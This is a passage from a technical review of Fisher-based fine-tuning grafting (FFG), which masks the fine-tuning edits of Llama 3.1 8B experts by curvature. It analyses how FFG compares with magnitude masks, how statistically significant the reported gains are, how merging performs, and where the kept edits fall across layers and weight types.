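Each weight has a curvature of 1, and the 0.9 means they affect the loss in nearly the same way. If the edits are (1, 1), both push the model in the same direction, and undoing both raises the loss by ½(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.9. If the edits are (1, −1), they mostly cancel, and undoing both raises the loss by only ½(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.1. The diagonal score is 1.0 in both cases.

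Reverting just one of the opposing edits raises the loss by 0.5, more than reverting both or keeping both. The two edits have identical scores, so the cut-off could easily fall between them, and FFG would then keep one and revert the other.

Interactions like this are probably common in a language model. Each row of a weight matrix computes one output number as a weighted sum of inputs, and for a given token, two weights in the same row interact in proportion to the product of their inputs. Weights whose inputs tend to be large at the same time therefore have large interaction terms. A 40% mask reverts about 4.8 billion edits, which form about 10¹⁹ pairs. Many of the interactions may cancel out, but the score doesn't guarantee that they do.

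Research on pruning suggests that this problem matters in practice. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, introduced a method that uses the whole Hessian. On a tiny network trained to compute XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is true), it deleted the correct weights every time, while Optimal Brain Damage and deleting the smallest weights did not. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, searched for sets of weights where the effects of removing them cancel out, by repeatedly swapping weights in and out. Their selections outperformed other methods at high sparsity. They conjecture that scoring each weight alone limits curvature-based pruning, which would help explain why deleting the smallest weights remains so competitive.

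A similar search over edits would reduce FFG's error, but it would also bring back the worry that the search builds a new solution instead of finding the expert's.

### Does v work as well as the empirical Fisher?

In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) tested whether Adam's v can replace the empirical Fisher in methods that already use it. They swapped v into six published set-ups and also ran a simple alternative that uses neither. One measure from each set-up is shown here, and higher is better for all of them.

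| Use | Model | Empirical Fisher | Adam's v | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging by weighted average | T5-Large, eight tasks | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Merging by gradient matching | RoBERTa | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Pruning 75% of weights | VGG-13, an image classifier | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuned values in only 0.5% of weights | BERT-Large | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Choosing a helpful task to train on first | BERT | 0.421 | 0.468 | 0.136 |
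| Protecting old skills in new training | small image network | 76.0 | 75.3 | 61.8 |

The fourth row is the closest to grafting, because all the other weights have their pretrained values. Masks based on v did as well there as masks based on the empirical Fisher, and both beat random masks by about nine points. Computing the empirical Fisher for the eight T5 models took about eight hours, while loading v took less than a tenth of a second.

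However, v seems to work well only after a reasonably long training run. When Li and colleagues merged each T5 model's best checkpoint instead of its final one, the average with v fell from 58.0 to 55.1, while the average with the empirical Fisher rose from 53.6 to 59.0. They think v hadn't accumulated over enough steps at the best checkpoints. If so, the 234-step instruction-following expert has the least trustworthy scores of the three Llama experts in the maps.

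These experiments support only the link between v and the empirical Fisher. They don't establish whether either one measures curvature. The pruning and masking tests compared v only with random selection, so they don't show that v provides information beyond the size of a weight or edit. All the models had fewer than a billion weights, and none of the tests used the product v·Δw².

### The case against the empirical Fisher

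Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) dispute the other link in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, arguing that the empirical Fisher doesn't generally contain useful information about curvature. It approaches the true Fisher at a minimum only if the model can represent the real data distribution and has seen enough data for its size. But large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. Each example's gradient is then close to zero, and so is the empirical Fisher, while the real curvature generally isn't (the bottom row of the yes-or-no table).

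The empirical Fisher can be a poor approximation of the true Fisher even when a model performs well. In one simple classification example, it was badly wrong for models with accuracies of 85% or more, but accurate for a model that reached only 73%. On a regression dataset, some training steps based on the empirical Fisher pointed almost directly away from those based on the true Fisher.

Kunstner and colleagues suggest that methods based on the empirical Fisher work well because it mainly measures *noise*, or how much the gradient varies between examples, and optimisers benefit from taking smaller steps where the noise is high. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) also mentions this explanation. Kunstner and colleagues say the name "empirical Fisher" is possibly "a fateful historical misnomer". On their reading, a high FFG score would identify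 a weight that moved a long way and had large gradients on individual training examples. That is still a sensible reason to keep an edit, but the score doesn't estimate how much the loss would rise without it.

One practical reply to this critique is that the empirical Fisher takes much less compute than the true Fisher. *WoodFisher* (2020), a pruning method, accepts the empirical Fisher's weaker guarantees for this reason. But Kunstner and colleagues point out that one can estimate the true Fisher with the same amount of compute by drawing one label per example from the model's predictions. That estimate would still need gradient calculations after training, which using v avoids.

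A better reply comes from measurements by Thomas and colleagues, though they also object to the name "empirical Fisher". They trained small networks on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels so they could calculate all three matrices exactly. Early in training the Hessian pointed in a different direction from the other two, but all three soon became closely aligned. The empirical Fisher was larger overall, which wouldn't affect a ranking. This is encouraging for FFG, but the measure of alignment depends mostly on the largest entries, while a 40% mask depends on the order of entries near the middle of the ranking.

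Training the experts in a single pass, as Mahdavinia and colleagues did, also helps, because every gradient in v then comes from an example the model hasn't trained on yet. Memorised answers therefore can't drive v to zero in the way Kunstner and colleagues describe.

Using v could still bias the scores of some weights relative to others. The yes-or-no example suggests that v overstates curvature for weights that matter mostly on tokens where the expert is overconfident, and understates it for weights that matter mostly where the expert is underconfident. The maps could therefore lean towards the parts of the model that handle text on which the expert is overconfident. Comparing the masks from v with masks from the true Fisher, estimated from the expert's own predictions, would show how much the map depends on the substitution, without requiring the full Hessian.

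### Reverting most of the edits at once

The score's formula is an approximation for small changes, but a 40% mask undoes 60% of the weight changes from fine-tuning. Even if each change is tiny, their total is not. Undoing all of them would restore the base model, removing the whole skill and raising the loss by as much as fine-tuning lowered it. Over changes this large, remaining slopes in the loss, interactions between changes and higher-order terms could all matter.

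Optimal Brain Damage stopped predicting the error accurately after 30% of the weights were deleted. That figure doesn't apply directly to FFG, because deleting a weight usually changes it much more than undoing an edit does. FFG's scores also only have to rank the edits correctly, which is easier than predicting the total damage. They could greatly underestimate the damage from reverting 4.8 billion edits and still rank the least useful ones lowest. Checking whether the ranking is right requires building the grafted model and testing it on the skill.

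## Whether the kept edits preserve the skill

FFG needs the optimiser's saved second moments, so Mahdavinia and colleagues trained their own experts from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They took the training data from Tülu 3, an open collection of prompts and example answers for turning a base model into an assistant, and sorted it by skill into five sets: maths, code, precise instruction following, general instruction following (116,871 examples) and knowledge recall (104,982 examples).

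AdamW updated every weight in a single pass through each training set. The learning rate rose over the first 3% of steps to a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁵ for precise instruction following, and then fell linearly. Panigrahi and colleagues had failed to find sparse masks in single-task experts trained with AdamW, so it wasn't obvious that sparse grafts would work here.

The maths expert scored 0.316 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 0.290 for the Tülu 3 model trained on all the skills together. The instruction expert scored 0.717 on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, compared with 0.715 for the Tülu 3 model. The code expert scored 0.788 on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, while the Tülu 3 model scored 0.866, so the code expert was noticeably weaker than it could have been.

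### How the scores change with density

Mahdavinia and colleagues built grafts of these three experts at a range of densities, with both FFG and magnitude masks, and tested each graft on its expert's skill. FFG matched or beat the magnitude mask throughout. Its lead was largest at 1–10% density, and on IFEval it led by 0.10 to 0.16 at 1–5%.

That lead is too large to be chance. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the standard error of the difference between two scores (roughly, the gap that luck alone would typically produce) is at most 0.03. The two methods differ only in whether the selection score includes v, so the low-density results are the best evidence that v carries information beyond the size of an edit. The earlier tests could not show this because they compared v with random selection.

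At 40% density, the setting for all the maps, both kinds of mask kept the experts' performance, so the test can't show which map better locates the skill. Random masks might pass it too. In *Bridging Training and Merging Through Momentum-Aware Optimization*, Moayedikia and Troncoso (2025) report that earlier work on DARE, which drops edits at random and scales up the rest, found that larger models can lose 90–99% of their edits with no loss of performance. Grafting doesn't scale up the surviving edits, so a random graft would probably do worse than DARE at the same density. A random mask at 40% would still have been a useful comparison.

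Mahdavinia and colleagues' table of expert scores also lacks a base-model score for comparison. The maths expert, which was trained without a code dataset, scored 0.700 on HumanEval, so much of the code expert's 0.788 may not depend on its own edits.

### Does reverting edits improve an expert?

Two of the grafts scored higher than the experts they came from. The code graft reached 0.834 on HumanEval at 20% density, compared with 0.788 for its expert. The maths graft reached 32.52% on MATH at 40% density, compared with 31.6% for its expert. Mahdavinia and colleagues suggest that FFG removes noisy edits and so improves generalisation.

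Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) report something similar for LLaMA-3-8B in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They restored weights to their pretrained values in the opposite order, starting with those that fine-tuning had changed most. Restoring 10% of the weights raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 57.69% to 59.60%.

If each of n problems is a single pass-or-fail trial, the standard error of the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ is

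√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

With the problem counts listed in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), this gives:

| | HumanEval | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 5,000 | 1,319 |
| Expert | 78.8% | 31.6% | 57.7% |
| After reverting edits | 83.4% | 32.5% | 59.6% |
| Gain in problems | 7.5 | 46 | 25 |
| Standard error (points) | 4.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
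| Gain in standard errors | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three gains are about the size of one standard error, which is what two equally good models would often produce by luck.

The single-trial assumption doesn't quite fit HumanEval. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the evaluation suite, which scores HumanEval by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten sampled programs passes the tests. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) lists the settings for HumanEval+, a version with stricter tests, and estimates pass@10 there from 20 samples per problem. If exactly one of the 20 is correct, the problem scores 0.5, because half of all possible sets of ten include that sample. Scores between zero and one vary less than passes and failures with the same average, so 4.3 points is an upper limit. The assumption does fit MATH, where the model gives one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely next token. But the published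 MATH score gives seven subjects equal weight, so the count of 46 problems is approximate.

A larger correction comes from testing both models on the same problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing models problem by problem, because hard problems tend to be hard for both and much of the noise cancels. Suppose each HumanEval problem were scored pass or fail, and the code expert and its graft differed on only 20 problems. The standard error would then be 2.7 points instead of 4.3, and the gain would be 1.7 standard errors. That would be some evidence of a real improvement, but the two gains are the best results from several densities and three skills, so they are likely to be partly luck.

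Varied answers also raise pass@10, since ten different attempts are more likely to include a correct one than ten near-copies. Moving weights back towards the base model might make the code expert's answers more varied without making a typical answer better. A score from one sample per problem would help distinguish greater variety from better answers.

So reverting edits is unlikely to hurt these experts much, but the results don't establish that it improves them. The rough 95% range for the HumanEval difference runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 13.

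Ye and colleagues have stronger evidence from another task. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on questions about places, sorting the training questions into five sets by how well the base model already knew the answers. With 1,920 training questions, restoring 20% of the weights raised accuracy for all five sets, by 1.2 to 9.9 points. The model trained on facts the base model didn't know gained the most, and had also been harmed the most by fine-tuning. It scored 45.0% with 1,920 training questions, compared with 55.3% with 240. Reverting edits can evidently repair an expert that fine-tuning has damaged. The code expert, whose score is weak, might have milder damage of the same kind.

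In the same experiment, accuracy on the questions about places fell below 4% when 60% of the weights were restored. The base model must have averaged at least 30%, judging by the boundaries Ye and colleagues used to group the test questions by how often it completed them correctly. These grafts were therefore worse than both of the models they combined, which is a clear sign that edits depend on one another. A 40% FFG mask also reverts 60% of the edits but keeps the skill. The experts differ in other ways, but the choice of edits surely explains much of the contrast.

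### A partial replication on a small model

There seems to be no published repeat of the Llama experiment. The closest is by Moayedikia and Troncoso, who followed the FFG procedure on BERT-base, a model of 110 million weights, fine-tuned with AdamW on four classification tasks. They replaced v with √(R·C), where R is a curvature estimate for the weight's row and C is one for its column. Their table of results gives these scores:

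| Task | Curvature, 5% density | Magnitude, 5% | Curvature, 20% | Magnitude, 20% | Full expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 0.646 | 0.556 | 0.675 | 0.642 | 0.685 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 0.780 | 0.698 | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.401 | 0.291 | 0.498 | 0.467 | 0.531 |

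As in the Llama sweep, curvature helped most when the mask was sparse, but no mask beat the full expert on any task.

The numbers in the paper's text don't match its table. For CoLA at 1% density, the table gives 0.312 for the curvature mask and 0.000 for the magnitude mask, while the text gives 0.020 and 0.030. For MRPC at the same density, the table gives 0.838 for the curvature mask and the text gives 11.4%. Both versions favour curvature at low density on the other three tasks, so the direction may be right, but the sizes of the gaps aren't reliable.

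### Merging as an indirect test

If FFG really separates useful edits from noise, experts should merge better after it removes the noise. Mahdavinia and colleagues tried this with all five experts. Their full method combines the masks with a curvature-weighted average, so that for each weight

merged edit = Σ √v · m · Δw / Σ √v

where both sums run over the experts. An expert with high curvature at a weight has more say in its final value, and a reverted edit counts as a vote for the base model's value. They compared this with several established methods. TIES, for example, keeps the largest edits, takes a vote on whether each weight should go up or down, and averages only the edits that agree with the result. Breadcrumbs discards both the smallest edits and the extreme ones.

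| Method | Maths | Code | Instructions | Average of five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFG + curvature weighting | 0.504 | 0.783 | 0.664 | 0.582 |
| The same with compressed v | 0.494 | 0.787 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| TIES | 0.475 | 0.748 | 0.629 | 0.565 |
| FFG + plain averaging | 0.458 | 0.771 | 0.601 | 0.560 |
| Plain averaging | 0.459 | 0.718 | 0.612 | 0.551 |
| Fisher-weighted averaging | 0.446 | 0.686 | 0.597 | 0.541 |
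| Curvature weighting, no FFG | 0.458 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.536 |
| Breadcrumbs | 0.453 | 0.722 | 0.529 | 0.502 |
| DARE | 0.335 | 0.619 | 0.470 | 0.417 |
| One model trained on all skills | 0.528 | 0.835 | 0.715 | 0.605 |

(The other two groups, general reasoning and factual recall, barely differ among the top seven methods.)

Adding FFG to plain averaging raises the average score by only 0.009. All of that gain comes from code, while maths is unchanged and instruction following drops slightly. The code gain of 0.053 is about nine HumanEval problems, again close to one standard error. This comparison alone is weak evidence that FFG removes harmful noise.

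Adding FFG to curvature weighting raises the average by 0.046, with gains in maths, code and instruction following. The maths gain alone is about four standard errors, so the combination seems to work. Curvature weighting without a mask scores below plain averaging, so it is fairer to say that the mask and the weighting help each other than to conclude, as Mahdavinia and colleagues do, that FFG is the most important part of their method.

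FFG and the weighting might interact through the merging formula. Since √v · |Δw| is the square root of the edit saliency, FFG removes the edits that contribute least to the numerator. But where v is small in every expert, the denominator is small too, so the merged edit can still be as large as any other. Weighting alone leaves these edits in flat directions in place, while FFG reverts many of them. This doesn't explain why removing them should help, since by FFG's estimate they hardly affect the loss.

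The lack of benefit from curvature weighting alone is easier to explain. If every expert has the same v at a weight, √v cancels and the formula becomes a plain average. Mahdavinia and colleagues found that the experts' second moments were very similar. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) derives that the benefit of curvature-aware merging depends on how much the models' curvatures differ, although in its own experiments this difference didn't predict which of three base models would benefit most. Similar curvature would explain a tie with plain averaging, but not a lower score. Most of the shortfall is in code, where it is only a little over one standard error.

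The merging results also depend on tuning. Mahdavinia and colleagues chose a separate sparsity for each expert, aiming for the sparsest mask that kept its skill, and did the same for the magnitude-based methods. When they used one sparsity for all experts, neither their method nor TIES did better than plain averaging. Plain averaging has no sparsity to tune, so if the team tuned on the benchmarks it reported, some of the masked methods' advantage could be overfitting. Because the team tuned each expert's sparsity, the masks in the merge also weren't necessarily the 40% masks on the maps.

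Even a clear merging gain would be only limited evidence about a mask, because merging also depends on how the expert models were trained. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* finds that learning rate, batch size and weight decay all affect how well models merge, and that an intermediate level of training noise gives the best results.

### Merging models found in the wild

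Merging methods that do well on purpose-built experts may not do well elsewhere. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took four chat models, including the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random subsets with six methods and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, which adds up scaled edits, gave reliable gains. With all 12 versions merged, it improved on the starting model by about 1% on average, compared with about 0.1% for TIES. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 13% of the two-version merges by task arithmetic beat the best single fine-tuned version, and no merge of more than two versions did.

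Hitit and colleagues didn't test FFG. They wanted a merged model with better general abilities, whereas Mahdavinia and colleagues wanted one that kept five separate skills. Hitit and colleagues also found that experts with clearly distinct roles, in maths and medicine, merged with negligible loss. Their main result is therefore not a failed replication of Mahdavinia and colleagues' work. But they used the same TIES threshold for every model, and Mahdavinia and colleagues also found no advantage over plain averaging when they fixed the sparsity. Where the two studies overlap, both found that discarding small edits isn't enough to beat a simple average.

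Moayedikia and Troncoso tried curvature weighting with Adam's v when merging their four BERT experts. At 20% density, this method averaged 0.482, compared with 0.459 for TIES. The whole advantage came from CoLA, where it scored 0.257 and TIES scored 0.123. On QNLI it scored lower than TIES, 0.414 compared with 0.460. Both methods averaged far below the separate experts' 0.661.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses Adam's v for pruning instead of grafting. It scored the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, with v and with an empirical Fisher recomputed from up to 2,048 text samples. At 70% and 90% sparsity, recomputing the Fisher brought no consistent improvement. This is further evidence that v is a good substitute for the empirical Fisher, but it doesn't test whether v can identify the edits that carry a skill.

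## Where the kept edits fall across layers and weight types

Mahdavinia and colleagues drew their maps at 40% overall density, which keeps about 3.2 billion edits. In these maps, some matrices keep most of their edits and others keep almost none. If FFG picked edits at random, every matrix would keep almost exactly 40% of its edits, because even the smallest of the seven weight types has over four million weights per layer.

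### Density by depth and weight type

Middle layers keep the largest share of their edits, and the first and last layers keep the smallest. Mahdavinia and colleagues found this pattern in every weight type, under both FFG and magnitude masks, but it is much more pronounced under FFG. For the maths expert, these are the extremes:

| Mask | Most reverted matrix | Least reverted matrix |
|---|---|---|
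| FFG | First-layer query, 99% reverted | Fifth-layer value, 18% reverted |
| Magnitude | First-layer value, 72% reverted | Layer 15 query, 45% reverted |

Under FFG, the share of edits kept in the densest matrix is 82 times the share kept in the sparsest, compared with only about two times under the magnitude mask.

The magnitude mask keeps the largest share of edits in the query and key matrices and the smallest in the value and output matrices, while FFG does the reverse. In the first-layer query matrix, the magnitude mask reverts about 70% of the edits and FFG reverts nearly all of them. In the fifth-layer value matrix, the magnitude mask reverts 58% and FFG reverts 18%.

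Both masks preserve the maths skill, so these densities reflect how each method ranks edits and don't identify the matrices that maths requires.

Two other studies give some independent support for the middle layers. The masks that Panigrahi and colleagues learned for RoBERTa were also concentrated there, and in the value matrices. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training only part of a model. It used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a compact addition to each chosen matrix. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% on GSM8K with additions only in the middle layers, compared with about 28% with additions in every layer. Training only the bottom or top fifth of the layers made results worse. These results show where training works well, but ordinary fine-tuning may put its useful edits elsewhere.

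Zhao and colleagues also found that the attention weights in published OLMo2 and Mistral models had moved furthest in the final layers. This seems to conflict with the Llama magnitude masks, which keep fewer edits in the late layers than in the middle ones. The models, training data and measures all differ. A few very large edits can dominate a layer's total distance, whereas a mask counts the edits above a cut-off.

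An early layer can be essential to a skill even if fine-tuning hardly needed to change it, so the lack of kept edits in the early layers doesn't show that they are unimportant. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on four datasets and ranked its 24 layers by importance. The first three layers were among the top seven for every dataset. They measured importance by interfering with the whole output of a layer's attention or feed-forward part, so the ranking reflects all the computation passing through the layer, not just what fine-tuning changed.

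### Why query and key edits drop in the ranking

FFG scores each edit by multiplying its square by Adam's second moment v. If query edits are typically larger than value edits but get lower scores, v must be much smaller in the query matrices.

The way Adam works makes this less surprising. Each step moves a weight by the learning rate times m/√v, where m is a running average of recent gradients. If v stays roughly constant during training, and one ignores weight decay (a small pull towards zero), the whole edit is

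Δw ≈ −(sum of learning rate × m) / √v

Substituting this into the FFG score cancels v:

v · Δw² ≈ (sum of learning rate × m)²

So FFG roughly ranks weights by how far plain SGD would have moved them given the same gradients. A magnitude mask ranks them by that distance relative to the usual size of the gradient, so it favours weights whose gradients were consistent, even if those gradients were tiny.

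Suppose training lasts 100 steps with a learning rate of 1. One query weight has a gradient of 1 at every step. One value weight has a gradient of 10 on 70 steps and −10 on the other 30.

| | Query weight | Value weight |
|---|---|---|
| Total gradient | 100 | 400 |
| √v | 1 | 10 |
| Size of edit | 100 | 40 |
| FFG score | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The query edit is 2.5 times as large as the value edit, but the value edit's score is 16 times as high. A similar difference between the real matrices would produce the reversal in the maps.

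*The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports the same difference in curvature between weight types in GPT-2 and LLaMA models during pretraining. Estimated average curvature was lowest in the token embedding, rose through the query and key matrices, the feed-forward matrices, and the value and output matrices, and was by far the highest in the normalisation weights. This order appeared within the first 2% of training and persisted. The estimates use labels drawn from the model's own predictions, so they approximate the true Fisher. That makes it less likely that FFG's preference for value matrices is just an error from using the empirical Fisher, although the models were much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B and hadn't been fine-tuned.

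An edit to a query matrix can affect a head's output only by shifting attention between tokens, while an edit to a value matrix changes the content the head takes from them. If a head already gives one token 99% of its attention, a small change in the match between query and key moves that share about 25 times less than if the head split its attention evenly between two tokens. This is probably part of the reason query weights have lower curvature, but the gap depends on the scale of the input. In experiments with random inputs, *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024) found that doubling that scale multiplied the curvature of the value weights by about 4 and that of the query weights by about 32. In models like Llama, a normalisation step before attention controls the scale.

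Curvature only estimates importance, but Zuo and colleagues tested the weight types directly. They trained LoRA additions to the query, key and value matrices, then switched off one type at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred next token changed. The value additions accounted for about 46% of the total effect, and the query and key additions for about 27% each. This matches FFG's ordering rather than the magnitude mask's, although a change in the preferred token's probability isn't the same as a change in skill.

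The curvature of the weight types doesn't explain how the kept edits vary with depth, because the pretraining measurements showed no clear trend from layer to layer. Edit size must partly explain it, since the magnitude masks also keep the most edits in the middle layers.

### Empty rows and columns

When FFG keeps no edits in a row of a query matrix, the grafted model computes one number in each query with the base model's weights. When it keeps none in a column, one input number has the same weights in every query as it did before fine-tuning.

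For the maths expert, Mahdavinia and colleagues counted the kept edits in each row and column of the query matrices in layers 0, 1, 29 and 30, which they chose because these were the sparsest. (They number the layers from 0 to 31.) They report that FFG kept no edits in more than 85% of the rows in each of the four matrices. The key matrices showed a similar pattern. Under the magnitude mask, most rows were only moderately sparse.

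The main text describes those rows as entirely reverted, but the appendix describes them as "almost entirely pruned", and the difference matters a lot. FFG keeps 1% of the query edits in the first layer. A random mask at that density would leave about 41 edits in each row of 4,096, so every row would be about 99% sparse and a chart of row sparsity would show a spike near 100%. Nearly empty rows are therefore no evidence of structure in this matrix. But a random 1% mask has only about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of emptying any given row, so completely empty rows would be overwhelming evidence of structure.

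The description of the first-layer masks adds to the uncertainty. Mahdavinia and colleagues report that the kept edits there form columns, with very few input features and almost no dense rows. The surviving 1% is about 168,000 edits, enough to fill 41 whole columns. If the kept columns ran the full height of the matrix, every row would contain edits. Both descriptions can be true only if the columns have gaps, with edits in a minority of rows.

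The masks for the token embedding also have stripes. A row stripe means FFG kept many edits to one token's list of numbers, and a column stripe means it kept edits to the same position in many tokens' lists. Curvature varies much more within the embedding than within other parts of a model, which *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* attributes to the difference between rare and frequent tokens.

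### How low is "extremely low-rank"?

Mahdavinia and colleagues conclude from the empty rows that FFG's masks are low-rank, and their abstract calls them "extremely low-rank". The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. A matrix of edits with only k non-empty rows can change only k output numbers, so its rank is at most k. If 85% of the 4,096 rows are completely empty, then

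rank ≤ 0.15 × 4,096 ≈ 614

This bound applies to the kept edits, the ones the grafted model uses. The mask's rank is not very informative, since a mask of all ones has rank 1 and keeps every edit.

The bound also fails if the rows are only nearly empty. A mask that keeps one edit per row, along the diagonal, has a density of 0.02%, but the resulting matrix has full rank, 4,096.

LoRA is a useful comparison because its user chooses the rank of the edit in advance. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) describes rank 16 as common but recommends 256 where memory allows, because ranks of 16 to 64 tended to be too low for code. Zuo and colleagues compared methods at ranks 4 to 32, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used ranks from 1 to 512. An edit of rank 614 would be about 38 times the common rank of 16 and higher than any rank in those experiments. A bound of 614 is low compared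 with 4,096, but "extremely low-rank" isn't a fair description of it.

The true rank could be much lower than the bound. If the first-layer query edits fill 41 columns, their rank is at most 41, and the phrase would be reasonable for that matrix. Comparing the number of weights also supports the phrase. LoRA at rank r trains 8,192 × r numbers for a matrix of this size, so 168,000 edits is about as many as LoRA trains at rank 20. Mahdavinia and colleagues could settle the question by computing the rank of the kept edits. Computing how many directions account for most of the edits' size would be better, because tiny edits can raise the exact rank.

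Without a mask, the edits from full fine-tuning are usually not low-rank. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) compares two published instruction-tuned models with their base versions and finds that nearly every matrix of edits has full rank or close to it. The one clear exception is the token embedding of Gemma 2B. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* examines the edits to Llama 2 7B from further training on code. Even early in training, the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the variance in these edits was 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks. So any low rank in the FFG masks is probably due largely to which edits FFG discards.

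However, that Llama 2 experiment showed a hint of the same depth pattern without FFG. Edits in the first and last layers had lower rank than those in the middle. Attention edits also had lower rank than feed-forward edits. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which examines the signals inside models instead of their weights, finds that fine-tuning shifts early layers along few directions and deeper layers along more. This is consistent with the emptied matrices in the early layers but not with those in the late layers.

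Mahdavinia and colleagues also cite the original LoRA paper as support for low-rank query and key edits. LoRA's success shows only that low-rank edits can be enough. Thinking Machines found that high-rank LoRA learned about as well as full fine-tuning on Tülu 3, which was used to train the Llama experts, and that most of the benefit came from the feed-forward matrices. Low-rank edits can therefore work well outside the query and key matrices.

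### Where most of the kept edits are

In the Llama paper, FFG keeps about 1% of the edits in the first-layer query and key matrices. These roughly 210,000 edits are about one in 15,000 of the 3.2 billion it keeps across the model. The abstract describes "extremely low-rank masks concentrated in early attention query/key projections and token embeddings", which a reader could easily take to mean that the maths skill sits in the early query and key matrices, although the results show almost the opposite.

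The sentence makes more sense if "concentrated" refers to the low-rank *structure*. The clearest empty rows and stripes are indeed in the early query and key matrices and the token embedding, but they are clear because so little else is left there. (The late query matrices have the same structure, and the abstract doesn't mention them.)

The body of the paper has a smaller problem of the same kind, since it places most of the overall density in the value and output matrices of the middle layers. Edits survive there at the highest *rate*, but those matrices are too small to hold most of the surviving edits. The value and output matrices of all 32 layers contain about 670 million weights, so even if FFG kept every edit to them, those edits would make up only 21% of all the edits it kept.

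Most of the kept edits are probably in the feed-forward matrices. Even if FFG kept all the value and output edits and 40% of the other edits outside the feed-forward matrices, the feed-forward matrices would still hold about 58% of the kept edits. The real share is probably higher, because FFG keeps relatively few query and key edits. But feed-forward matrices also contain 70% of the model's weights, so a random mask would also keep mostly feed-forward edits. The majority therefore isn't evidence that fine-tuning mainly added new content instead of redirecting attention.

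Training experiments provide better evidence that the feed-forward part matters. On Llama 3.1 8B, Thinking Machines compared LoRA on the attention matrices alone at rank 256 with LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone at rank 128. Both trained about 250 million parameters, and the feed-forward version learned better. Applying LoRA to the attention matrices as well did not improve it further.

### Structured between matrices, diffuse within some

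An edit's chance of survival varies greatly with its layer and weight type. If the report of completely empty rows is right, the sparsest query matrices also have structure within them. In the densest matrices, the value and output matrices of layers 1 to 16, Mahdavinia and colleagues found masks that looked mostly random. From layer 17 onwards, regions appear in which the three skills differ. The map shows that a fifth-layer value edit had an 82% chance of surviving, but it gives little indication of which 18% did not survive.

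It is also hard to call a mask of 3.2 billion edits a location, since structured localisation requires a *small* sufficient set. A map at 5% density, where FFG clearly beats the magnitude mask, would better show where the most useful edits are, and it might look quite different. A stricter cut-off would probably remove still more edits from the query and key matrices, but it is hard to predict from the 40% map how the remaining edits would be divided between the value, output and feed-forward matrices.

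## How the maths, code and instruction-following masks differ

Mahdavinia and colleagues compared the three experts by laying their 40% masks over one another. On the resulting maps, a position is white if all three masks keep the edit there, dark if all three revert it, and coloured if only one or two keep it. The skills differ in density, and the order depends on the weight type:

| Weight type | Densest to sparsest | Where the difference appears |
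|---|---|---|
| Query, key | Maths, code, instructions | All layers, most clearly in the middle |
| Value, output | Maths, code, instructions | Slight |
| Gate, up, down | Instructions, code, maths | Layers 23 to 31 |

In the query and key matrices, the maths mask often keeps twice the share of edits that the instruction-following mask keeps. In the late feed-forward matrices, the instruction-following mask is clearly the densest, and the code mask is only slightly denser than the maths mask. The maths mask is also the sparsest in the feed-forward matrices of the first two layers, but that gap then disappears until layer 23.

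Some of these differences follow from others, because every mask keeps 40% of its expert's edits and a mask that is denser in one place must be sparser elsewhere. The query and key matrices of all 32 layers hold about 670 million weights, and the feed-forward matrices of layers 23 to 31 hold about 1.6 billion. If the instruction-following mask kept 12 percentage points fewer of the query and key edits than the maths mask, the edits this freed would be enough to make it 5 points denser in the late feed-forward matrices. The differences in attention and feed-forward density may therefore largely be a single result.

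Mahdavinia and colleagues say the differences "seem natural". They expect attention to matter more for maths, which requires a model to understand complicated patterns between tokens, and suggest that instruction following may rely more on the features that feed-forward layers extract. They offered this explanation after seeing the maps, and the opposite result would also be easy to explain. A model told to write exactly three paragraphs without commas must keep attending to the prompt, so attention ought to matter for following instructions. Maths requires stored facts and procedures, which many researchers place in the feed-forward layers.

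### How much overlap to expect by chance

Masks overlap even when they have nothing to do with each other. If three independent masks have densities d₁, d₂ and d₃, then

share kept by all three = d₁ · d₂ · d₃

share reverted by all three = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)

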